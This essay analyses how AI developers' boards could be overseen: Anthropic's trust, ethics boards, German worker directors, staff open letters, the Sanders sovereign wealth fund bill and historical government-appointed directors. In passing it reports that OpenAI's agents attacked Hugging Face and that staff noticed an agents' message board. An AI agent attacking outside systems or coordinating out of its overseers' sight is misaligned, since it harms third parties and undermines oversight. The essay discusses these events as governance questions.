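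The trust should matter more when the founders leave. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the founders' special vote ends about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T share, and its directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to it obtained the share.

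### Could the trust stop a dangerous release?

Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic will release a model next month, and conclude that the release is worth +40 to the company and −110 to society, as in the earlier example. They can advise the directors to hold the model back. The three directors they elected can propose a delay at a board meeting and vote for it, but they need a fourth vote. The obvious candidate is the seventh director, whom the nominating committee helped choose.

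If their own directors refuse, the trustees can replace them. But they would have to find three people willing to join a divided board at short notice, and the model might be on sale before those people had read the test results. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the board "may not be able to remove a majority". The power to appoint directors works over months or years, so it suits trustees who think a board has become careless in general but is a poor way to stop a particular model.

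The directors could legally approve the release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation committed to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, so its directors may count all the harm to outsiders, but they do not have to give it any particular weight. OpenAI's directors have less freedom, because they may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. The trust gives Anthropic's directors an electorate that doesn't profit from the release, but it doesn't make their legal duty any stricter.

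There is no public record of the trust delaying a model or changing a safety decision, and its known decisions are all appointments. This is only weak evidence that the trust has no effect. Private advice would not appear in the public record, and a director may behave differently from the start because she knows that people without shares will decide whether she stays. But outsiders cannot tell whether the trust is working well or doing little. A yearly statement listing the subjects on which the trustees had advised the company, and whether it had agreed, would help them judge without revealing secrets about any model.

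### The case for appointments, and the critics' answer

The case for this design is that people who gain nothing from a release choose the directors, who then run the company in the usual way. The trustees have to judge whether candidates are honest, careful and independent, but they don't have to assess each model. Judging people in this way is much easier than predicting whether a model will misbehave, and five part-time trustees can reasonably do it.

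Anthropic also presented the arrangement as steadier than OpenAI's. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled telling worried investors and clients that it "can't happen to us" after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The claim has some merit. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, while Anthropic's must at least take those profits into account. Trustees who are unhappy can also replace a single director, whereas OpenAI's board went straight to removing the chief executive.

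The investors were asking whether a few people concerned about the mission could suddenly overturn the company's management, and Israel reassured them that this could not happen. A critic of the trust would consider that same limit a flaw.

Critics have objected most to the trust's unpublished terms. In October 2026, loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A supermajority of shareholders can also rewrite the trustees' rules. In 2024 Israel replied to one version of this worry by saying that Amazon and Google, then Anthropic's largest backers, held no voting shares and would not count towards that supermajority. Israel did not say how large the supermajority was or which shareholders could form it.

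The registration statement has since made the structure much clearer. The details about the seventh seat were worth asking for, because an outsider who knew only that the trust would elect "a majority" would have misjudged who controls the board. Anthropic defends its plans for ending the special shares as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Some flexibility is reasonable in an untested design, since trustees can make mistakes too, but the people most likely to want a change are those the trust has just obstructed.

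The trustees also depend on Anthropic's managers for most of what they know about the company. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If those evaluators sent their findings to the trustees as well as to managers, the trustees would have a second account of how safe the models were and how well the trustees' directors were overseeing them.

The pressure on all of these people will grow. At the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a delayed release but would find a long series of delays hard to afford. On the first day of trading, Amodei said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic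 CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the trust exists in case he or a successor does not, and it could then rely on only three of the seven directors.

### Ethics boards

An outside body could also oversee a developer without choosing its directors. Jonas Schuett, who proposed internal audit for AI developers, considered this option with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023). By an ethics board they mean a group that works to reduce the risks from a company's AI, separate from the board of directors. They identify five choices that a company has to make:

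1. **Responsibilities.** The ethics board could advise directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, interpret the company's ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers.
2. **Legal structure.** It could be part of the company or a separate body, such as a nonprofit or a trust. Managers have less control over a separate body, but can more easily keep it uninformed.
3. **Membership.** Someone has to decide how many members there are, what they know, and who appoints and removes them.
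4. **Decision-making.** The members need voting rules, and their decisions may bind the company or only advise it.
5. **Resources.** They need money, staff and access to information, preferably from a source that the company can't cut off when it is annoyed.

In these terms, Anthropic's trust is a separate body with binding power over a few appointments and advisory power over everything else.

In March 2019 Google announced a much weaker form of outside oversight, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and they could only advise. Thousands of employees and outside supporters objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew.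 Google cancelled the council on 4 April, a little over a week after announcing it and before it had met.

Google's council had no legal existence, money or fixed terms to help it survive a controversy, and Google could end it with a blog post. Choosing different members might not have saved it, because any group that included both conservatives and progressives would have annoyed someone.

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. This group of outside experts has ruled on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram since late 2020. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, so the company cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking that money back. The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on wider policy, but Meta must reply to them.

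Its best-known case shows both kinds of power. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend President Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but ruled that the company could not make the suspension indefinite without any standard for doing so. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook set a two-year suspension.

The Oversight Board has had less success in finding out what the company does. Later in 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* revealed how a programme called cross-check gave prominent users special treatment. The board then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme, even though the board had asked about it during the Trump case. Meta had followed the board's rulings on individual posts, but in January 2025 it changed policies that affect millions of posts, ending its American fact-checking programme and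 loosening its rules on hateful speech. The board said in April that Meta had announced these changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

An AI developer could repeat this pattern by letting an ethics board rule on one product at a time while keeping decisions about training and internal use for itself. The analogy is limited because a company can restore a wrongly deleted post, but it can't recall a model that has already helped someone attack a hospital. An ethics board for AI would therefore need binding power before release and a right to the test results.

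All three companies helped choose their first overseers. Facebook picked the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, who then chose other members together with the company. Outside institutions could name some overseers instead. At Anthropic, for example, a national academy of sciences and a group of universities could each name one of the five trustees, while the other three continued to choose their own successors. The institutions might name eminent people with little time for the work, and many universities accept money from AI companies, so the nominees would need to meet the same rule against financial ties. But two trustees who did not owe their seats to Anthropic or the other trustees would make it harder for the trust to leave a seat empty for months without explaining why.

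## Worker directors: German codetermination and the AI workforce

Shareholders, founders and trustees choose the directors of the main AI developers. In Germany, employees choose some directors too, under a system called codetermination. Much of German industry has used this system since the early 1950s, so it has a far longer record than Anthropic's trust. Some American legislators want to copy it, mainly to give ordinary workers more say. At an AI developer, it could also put people who build the models and know their faults on the board.

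### Half the seats, but not control

Employees of a German company elect members only to its supervisory board, which oversees the executives on the management board. The employees' share of seats depends mainly on the size of the workforce.

| Company | Seats employees elect | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 employees | None, except at some older stock corporations | Does not arise |
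| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | The shareholders' directors have a majority |
| More than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair has a second vote |
| Coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | Half | A neutral member decides |

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) explains that employees elect worker directors by secret ballot, and that these directors usually also serve on the works council. The council is a separate body that represents staff on everyday matters such as working hours, safety and dismissals. At larger companies, unions can nominate some candidates from outside the company, and managerial staff have at least one seat of their own.

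Suppose a company's supervisory board has ten shareholder directors, who want to close a factory, and ten worker directors, who oppose it. If two successive votes tie 10–10, the chair can cast an extra vote and approve the closure 11–10. The chair normally comes from the shareholders' side, because the shareholder directors can choose one alone if the full board fails to reach a two-thirds majority. Unions had wanted equal power, but the Social Democrats conceded the tie-break to their business-friendly coalition partner in 1976, according to *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a review by Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy for EPI, a Washington think tank.

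Half the seats still gives worker directors much more influence than a third would. On the board of twenty, they need to persuade only one of the shareholders' directors to win a vote 11–9. With four seats on a board of twelve, they would need to persuade three.

### What worker directors have changed

Companies with worker directors tend to be larger than those without, so simply comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of the directors with the effect of size. Jäger and colleagues used a 1994 German reform to avoid this problem. Until then, nearly all stock corporations, even small ones, had to give employees a third of their board seats. A last-minute political compromise abolished the rule for small companies that incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, but kept it permanently for existing ones.

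Jäger and colleagues compared companies incorporated in the two years before that date with those incorporated in the two years after it. They made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check whether the older and younger companies differed for some other reason. The rule clearly affected boards. Among small listed companies, employees held about 30% of seats at the older ones and 3% at the younger ones.

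Worker directors in Germany had hardly any effect on wages. The estimated increases in what a company paid comparable employees range from 0.4% to 2.3%, which are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the main comparison rules out an effect above about 4%. American unions are usually associated with wages 10% to 20% higher.

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with a say in governance would consume a company's assets and drive investors away. The 1994 reform offers no support for this prediction. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarises an earlier draft of the study, reports long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% larger at companies with worker directors. That difference is surprisingly large, and *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) now describes capital intensity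 at these companies as "if anything, slightly higher".

The study's main limitation is that it tested the weaker form of codetermination, mostly at small companies. Fewer than 7% of the younger stock corporations had at least 500 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands, so a German-style law would give their staff half the board seats. The evidence on that rule is less reliable, because companies just above and just below its 2,000-employee threshold may differ in other ways.

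Interviews and surveys help explain why the effects are small. Boards usually seek consensus, and worker directors often defer to the shareholders' side on strategy. In Sweden, more than 90% of directors said worker representatives had a large impact on working conditions, but those representatives were almost silent when the board discussed strategy. Fewer than 5% of Finnish representatives said they influenced decisions on strategy, production or investment. One reported hearing of plans only after management had decided on them, when only details were open to negotiation.

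Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, also looked at whole economies and found no effect of codetermination reforms on wages or growth, although country-level estimates are imprecise. They suggest that the laws give workers little authority, that European staff already had informal influence, and that unions and labour law were dealing with many of the same problems. The results might not apply well to the United States because Europe's labour relations are cooperative, although a 2025 study of large French companies, where relations are much more hostile, found similar results.

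This evidence largely answers the objection that worker directors would ruin an AI developer. It also suggests that they would seldom stop a release, because worker directors usually defer on strategic decisions of that kind.

### Debt, caution and Volkswagen

Employees have some reason to be more cautious than shareholders. Shareholders get most of the profit if a risky project succeeds, but employees lose their jobs if it bankrupts the company. Lenders are in a similar position to employees, so they might charge lower interest to companies where employees have a say.

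Studies disagree on whether worker directors make companies financially safer. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used the 1994 reform to study companies where workers held a third of the seats, and found no clear effect on debt or borrowing costs. Chen Lin, Thomas Schmid and Yuhai Xuan, in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* (2018), studied larger companies where employees held half. These companies borrowed more and on better terms, which the paper attributes to the interests that workers share with banks. More debt can make a company fragile, so this doesn't prove that worker directors made companies safer. The evidence that they protect jobs is firmer. According to research that EPI cites, Scandinavian companies with worker directors were less likely to lay off staff in the recession after 2008, and more likely to cut hours or pay instead.

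This kind of caution can leave misconduct undetected, as happened at Volkswagen. From about 2006 its engineers developed software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company eventually admitted that about 11 million cars contained the software.

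Worker directors had more influence at Volkswagen than at almost any other company. They held ten of the twenty seats on the supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which had a strong interest in local jobs, appointed two more directors. A special law required a two-thirds majority of the board to build or move a factory. When the diesel emissions scandal broke in September 2015, the board's acting chair was Berthold Huber, a former head of the metalworkers' union.

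There is no public evidence that the worker directors knew about the software, and the shareholders' directors did not stop the fraud either, so the case doesn't show that worker directors made things worse. But it does show that employees on a board may not hear what a few engineers are hiding. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by testing cars on the road, and American regulators then pursued it.

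Better information might not have been enough. Diesel sales kept factories busy, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no vote at Volkswagen. A worker director who discovered the fraud early would have had to choose between those people's health and her colleagues' jobs. Managers can also corrupt employee representatives. A few years earlier, a German court had convicted Volkswagen's personnel chief, Peter Hartz, over nearly €2 million in secret bonuses to the head of the works council, who also sat on the supervisory board.

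### Protecting workers and checking developers

Most current proposals aim to protect employees from decisions about their own work. Senator Tammy Baldwin introduced the Reward Work Act in 2018. It would bar a company from listing its shares on an American stock exchange unless employees elected at least a third of its directors, with one vote each. It would also stop companies from buying back their own shares on the open market. (The Accountable Capitalism Act, a bill on federal charters from the same year, would set the share at 40%.)

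Baldwin's bill was not written for AI and would affect developers very unevenly. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the bill would not cover it yet. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the AI researchers would be a small minority of more than 180,000 voters. Anthropic is listed and has seven directors. If it kept all seven, it would need to add four worker directors for workers to hold at least a third of the seats. Those four and the three directors whom Anthropic's trust elects could then vote seven to four to hold back a model, even if the founders objected.

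A worker director might not want to oppose the release in the earlier example. At an ordinary Delaware company, she would owe the same duties as the other directors, so the release would count as a gain of 40 for her too. As an employee, she would also fail the stock exchange's independence test, so she could not join a safety committee like the one Fan and Nguyen propose.

Europe has a more ambitious plan. International High-level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work's *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, a June 2026 booklet from a group that Spain's government set up, appears on an Oxford University website. It makes two proposals that bear on boards:

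- Works councils could veto AI systems that affect work, such as software for hiring, monitoring or evaluating staff. At multinational companies, both the board and the European works council would have to approve the system by majority vote. The company would pay for an AI expert to advise the council.
- Employees would elect a third of the board at companies with 50 to 1,000 staff and half at larger ones. The committee wants full parity, as in German coal and steel, without the shareholders' second vote.

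The workplace veto is meant for companies that buy AI, and it would not cover a model that a developer sells to others. But developers now use their own models to write code and do research, which affects their employees' work, so a developer's works council could veto the internal use of a new model. OpenAI's safety committee may not have that power. Most of this coding and research happens in the United States, however, where labour law limits employers' ability to set up or fund bodies that bargain for their staff. Even sympathetic researchers admit that evidence on full parity is scarce.

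Proposals for developers' own staff have mostly concerned their right to speak out. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, but not for seats on the board.

Protecting jobs can conflict with protecting the public. A worker representative may support a dangerous product because it keeps her colleagues employed, as at Volkswagen. To protect the public, she may have to vote for a delay that costs her colleagues their bonuses.

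### Employees who own shares

Employees' caution depends on how they are paid. In the earlier example, success raised the company's value from 500 to 600, and disaster, with a 10% chance, wiped it out. Compare two employees, each of whom would lose $100,000 in pay if the company failed:

- A German machinist owns no shares. The release costs her an expected 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000.
- An AI engineer owns $1 million of shares. She can expect to gain 0.9 × $200,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $80,000 on them, or $70,000 after the risk to her job.

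Once the engineer's shares are worth more than $125,000, they outweigh her fear for her job, and many employees of frontier developers hold many times that amount. The calculation leaves out any pay rise for the machinist if the project succeeds, as well as the employees' concern for other people, which may be strong at a company like Anthropic. But it means that we can infer little from German evidence of cautious workers about people who are also large shareholders.

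### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

Three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so they could credibly threaten to leave without facing unemployment.

The letter shows that a developer's staff can have far more power than a few votes on a board would give them. OpenAI could not have operated without its employees, and Altman was back within days. The employees used this power against a board that was trying to check the chief executive. An elected worker director who had voted to dismiss him would probably have lost her seat at the next election.

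Employees had an obvious financial motive to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their stakes at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. Many employees also admired Altman or feared that years of work would be lost, and some later described pressure from colleagues to sign. The signatures alone don't show how much each motive mattered.

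The letter is not evidence that employees opposed safety. The directors had not told staff that a model was dangerous, and they refused to explain what Altman had done. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and Mira Murati, who had her own complaints about Altman. The employees might have reacted differently if the board had shown them a failed safety test and asked for a two-month delay.

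### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress if that became necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

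akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatures on the first day, 28 July. It had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They included senior scientists at all four companies and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The list is good evidence that concern extends well beyond safety teams, since engineers who train models and staff who sell them also signed. But signing carried little risk, as both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman also said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

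The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that a Google researcher thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred planning it to improvising it in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

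The statement concerns companies slowing down together, which is the most important point for a worker director. Experts interviewed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) said that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less careful rivals. But a director votes only on her own company's model. A director who sincerely signed the statement in July could vote for a risky release in August, reasoning that a competitor would otherwise get there first.

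The signatures also do not show whom the staff would elect. A count reprinted by thezvi, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the first-day signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is too high because some Google signatories work in other divisions. Many employees who agreed with the statement had probably not seen it yet. Still, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter within days. A candidate who promised to protect the share price might easily beat one who promised to delay models.

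Another staff letter is a slightly better test, because the employees asked their own companies to give something up. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged the companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. The contracts were small compared with either company's revenue, so we still can't infer from this letter how staff would vote on a flagship model.

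### Inside knowledge and fear of dismissal

The best argument for worker directors at a developer is that they know things other directors don't. When OpenAI employees noticed the agents' message board in May 2026, a worker director could have heard about it from them over lunch, without waiting for a manager's report, and told the other directors whether it was unusual. Such knowledge would ease the shortage of information that made outside directors harmful in Duchin and colleagues' study.

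Codetermination works only if employees dare to speak. Some signatories of the 2024 letter said they feared retaliation, and asked companies not to withhold earned benefits from employees who criticised them. Until that spring, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that could cost them their vested equity if they criticised the company. On the first day of "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, even though their employers largely supported it. They may have feared their managers, online abuse or visa trouble. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI later dismissed, had signed by name, but there is no evidence that she was dismissed for signing.

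German law forbids companies to penalise worker directors for doing their job. A company can normally dismiss a works council member only for serious misconduct, and only with the consent of the council or a court. In the United States, employers can dismiss most employees without giving a reason. A law for AI developers would need to protect worker directors during their term and for some time afterwards, and to let their shares continue to vest if the company dismissed them.

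Rules on who may vote and stand for election could also help. A developer's technical staff could elect one director separately, just as German managerial staff have their own seat, so that a large sales department did not decide every seat. Employees could also, as German unions do, choose someone from outside the company who owned no shares and did not need a manager's approval to keep her job. But she would know less about the models than an engineer who worked on them every day, and the people who elected her would still own shares.

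## Directors chosen by the government: the Sanders bill and its American precedents

Unlike shareholders, trustees and employees, a government can claim to represent everyone a dangerous model might injure. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would put federal representatives on the boards of large AI companies. Presidents have chosen directors for private companies before, at a railroad, a satellite operator and two mortgage companies.

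### A 50% tax, paid in shares

The bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government owns on the public's behalf. AI companies would pay a 50% tax into the fund in newly issued shares of their own. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more for the fund to own half of the total. Existing investors would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares, even as pay for its staff, the fund would receive an equal number.

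The tax would apply once a company's annual receipts from AI exceed $200 million. It would cover developers of models that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, as well as data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Nvidia, Dell and Tesla as companies likely to be taxed. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, and the fund would own half of the AI business only.

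Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The Senate majority leader would supply names for four seats: the chair and members with backgrounds in labour, AI, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply names for the vice-chair and for experts in fund management and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms. They could not own shares in an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years afterwards.

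The leaders who write the lists need only consult senior members of the other party, and only on five of the seven seats. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write every list. Sanders's office nevertheless describes the lists as bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

Commissioners may not sit on company boards, so they would choose representatives to do it. These directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill makes advancing these goals a proper purpose even when it costs the other shareholders money, and it overrides company charters and state law on directors' duties. Nobody could sue a representative or challenge a board's decision for advancing the goals.

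In the earlier example of a release worth +40 to the company and −110 to society, a representative could therefore count all the harm and vote against the release. The fund would give up an expected gain of 20, and outsiders would avoid an expected 150 of harm. But the bill doesn't rank the five goals. A representative more worried about jobs at the company could cite worker welfare and vote for the release, and the bill gives no member of the public a right to sue her over that vote.

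### Half the votes, or the whole board

The bill does not specify a number of board seats. The commission must elect as many representatives as the fund's shares allow, which Reason interprets as a number proportional to the fund's stake, or about half the board.

Ordinary voting rules could give the fund far more seats. Under Delaware's default rule, each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, so a holder of exactly half the votes can fill every seat if any other shareholder doesn't vote. If Meta's separated AI business had the same owners as Meta, the tax would cut Mark Zuckerberg's share of its votes from about 56% to 28%, and the fund would hold 50%.

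The tax could also weaken the safety arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, probably by accident, because a company must pay it in every class of its shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through a single Class T share, so Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second one to the fund. The trustees and the commission would then have one vote each, and a tie would normally leave the sitting directors in place. The same problem would affect the special shares through which OpenAI's nonprofit controls its commercial company. Congress could exempt shares that carry votes but no profits, but that would also exempt some shares held by founders.

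### The objections

The American Action Forum mainly objects that officials would use the companies for political ends. Developers might ask their government directors for rules that keep out new competitors, and customers might choose the developer with the best connections at the White House. Other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, told Reason the bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism".

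David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, warned that a government that owned AI could use it to monitor citizens, rewrite history and punish conservatives, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. He was responding to Sanders's outline, before the bill's text came out. The bill gives the commission no direct say over what a model tells its users, but a board that can replace the chief executive has plenty of influence over what the model says.

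The government's recent dealings with other industries give this objection some support. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum's *AI*, beginning with a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the government veto certain decisions. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials said they would use the veto, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. The threat of a veto can therefore change a company's plans quickly, but officials used this one to save jobs at a particular plant, and they might do the same for an AI developer's data centres.

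The American Action Forum also expects the bill to slow innovation. Some slowing is the purpose of the bill, since Sanders wants Americans to "have the ability to slow it down". The objection is stronger for new companies. A founder who expects to lose half of her company when its receipts reach $200 million may start it abroad, and the bill's rules against relocation apply only to companies that began in the United States.

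Reason argues that companies run against their own financial interests would earn little for the fund. I would also expect pressure in the other direction.

The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office estimates that a $7 trillion fund would pay more than $1,000 to every American. The payments could not require the fund to sell shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, though he admits that many of these companies make no profit. Once households relied on the payments, a commissioner who delayed a lucrative model would in effect be reducing their income.

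The last objection is that a single shareholder would have directors at every competitor. The Clayton Act, an American competition law, bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, because a shared director makes it easy for rivals to stop competing. The fund would send different people to each board, but the same commission would choose them all. The bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct or has that effect. The American Action Forum asks how anyone could enforce this rule when every representative has the same goals.

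That ban could also prevent one of the bill's best uses. An owner with directors on every board could arrange the joint slowdown that "Pacing the Frontier" aims to make possible, but doing so would have the effect of coordinating competitors, so the bill needs an exception for safety.

### The supporters' case and the bill's prospects

Sanders responds to the charge of political control by saying that the commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". This is a fair point about companies whose founders hold most of the votes, but it is weaker in practice because the accountability would be indirect. Voters would elect the president and Congress, who would choose the commissioners, who would choose the directors.

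Supporters also point out that the industry likes the idea of a public fund, and the sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI's proposal would give citizens a share of the gains, while Sanders told reporters that he wanted to go further than Sam Altman by letting the public "stand up and say no". He described the industry's approach as offering "5% of our profits", Columbia Gorge News reported. President Trump has also discussed public stakes with the companies, in talks that centred on voluntary gifts of shares.

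The bill had no listed cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In December 2026 Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive a different bill in January, which would ban AI that surpasses human abilities.

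### Christopher Stone's public directors

A public director is a board member whom a government or regulator chooses to represent the public. The modern theory of the role owes much to Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who argued in *Where the Law Ends* (1975) that fines often fail to change large companies. Shareholders pay the fine, while the managers of the division responsible may hardly notice it. Those managers also have reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. Stone wanted the law to change how a company gathers information and makes decisions.

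Hirschtick's (1976) review of the book describes the plan. A new Federal Corporations Commission would appoint "general public directors" at the largest companies, 262 of them on 1973 figures. These directors would work half-time and have their own staff. Their nine functions would include checking that the company obeyed the law, acting as its conscience and running a hotline for whistleblowers.

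The staff and the hotline are the strongest parts of the design. OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff of its own, and a public director with a hotline might have heard about the agents' message board in May 2026. Hirschtick's one criticism was that Stone asked these directors to do too much. Stone had already argued that they would be worth having even as "a more obtrusive, nagging reminder" of a company's obligations. That is a poor reason to create hundreds of posts, because a symbolic director may reassure the public without making anyone safer.

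Jones and Goldberg (1982), in *Governing the Large Corporation*, defended public directors on democratic grounds. They conceded that such directors might not improve companies' behaviour, but thought they would make companies' social decisions more legitimate. In an article for *Directors & Boards*, the corporate governance scholar Charles Elson called government directors "bad news" for their colleagues and for investors, and thought the directors' own position "precarious".

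### Union Pacific

Congress chartered the Union Pacific in 1862 to build part of the first transcontinental railroad, and supported it with land and loans. An amending act of 1864 provided for five government directors, who sat with 15 directors elected by the shareholders. The government directors, unlike the others, did not need to own shares.

On paper, these five directors had better access than most outside directors have today. The act put at least one of them on every committee and required them to inspect the line and answer the Secretary of the Interior's questions. They did send *Reports of the government directors of the Union Pacific Railroad Company* to the Secretary, and in 1869 the U.S. president forwarded their report on the company's board election to the Senate.

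The government directors still failed to prevent a major corporate scandal. The railroad's leading shareholders also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company that built the line, and used it to charge the railroad far more than the work cost. Oakes Ames, a congressman and major shareholder, sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to other members of Congress, and a House committee investigated the sales. In 1873 the House censured Ames and another congressman, James Brooks, who had been one of the government directors when he obtained his shares.

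The other 15 directors could outvote the five government directors, who could report what they learned through their access but could not stop a contract. Brooks's conduct is a good argument for the Sanders bill's strict rules on commissioners' investments. The bill does not extend those rules to the representatives who would sit on the boards, and requires only that they be "qualified".

### Comsat

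In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a compromise. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) explains that Congress refused to give the country's satellite system to the telephone companies alone and also rejected government ownership. Comsat was a for-profit company, not a government agency. Lee Loevinger, who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, told the COMSAT History Project that he had suggested letting the president appoint some of the directors. He believed the suggestion helped break a deadlock in the Senate.

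Under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, the president appointed three of the Communications Satellite Corporation's 15 directors, with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies at first elected six, and other shareholders elected six. If those two groups disagreed, the president's three directors could decide the vote, so they were in a stronger position than the five government directors at Union Pacific.

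But the act gave the presidential directors no special duty to the public, no staff and nobody in government to report to. The White House (1975) announced that President Ford would nominate George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors. Meany was still running the country's largest labour organisation, so he must have had little time for Comsat. Comsat's own staff prepared the board's papers, according to the *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984). There is little public evidence that the presidential directors changed a major decision.

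### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks, which gives the banks money to lend again. Congress created both companies to support housing, but private shareholders owned them. By the early 2000s, shareholders elected 13 of the 18 directors at each company, and the U.S. president appointed the other five for terms of about a year.

The law required the president's choices to include people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, and someone with a record of representing consumers or low-income households. Three of the five seats therefore went to industries that profited when the companies bought more loans. The appointees owed the company the same duties as other directors and received shares as part of their pay.

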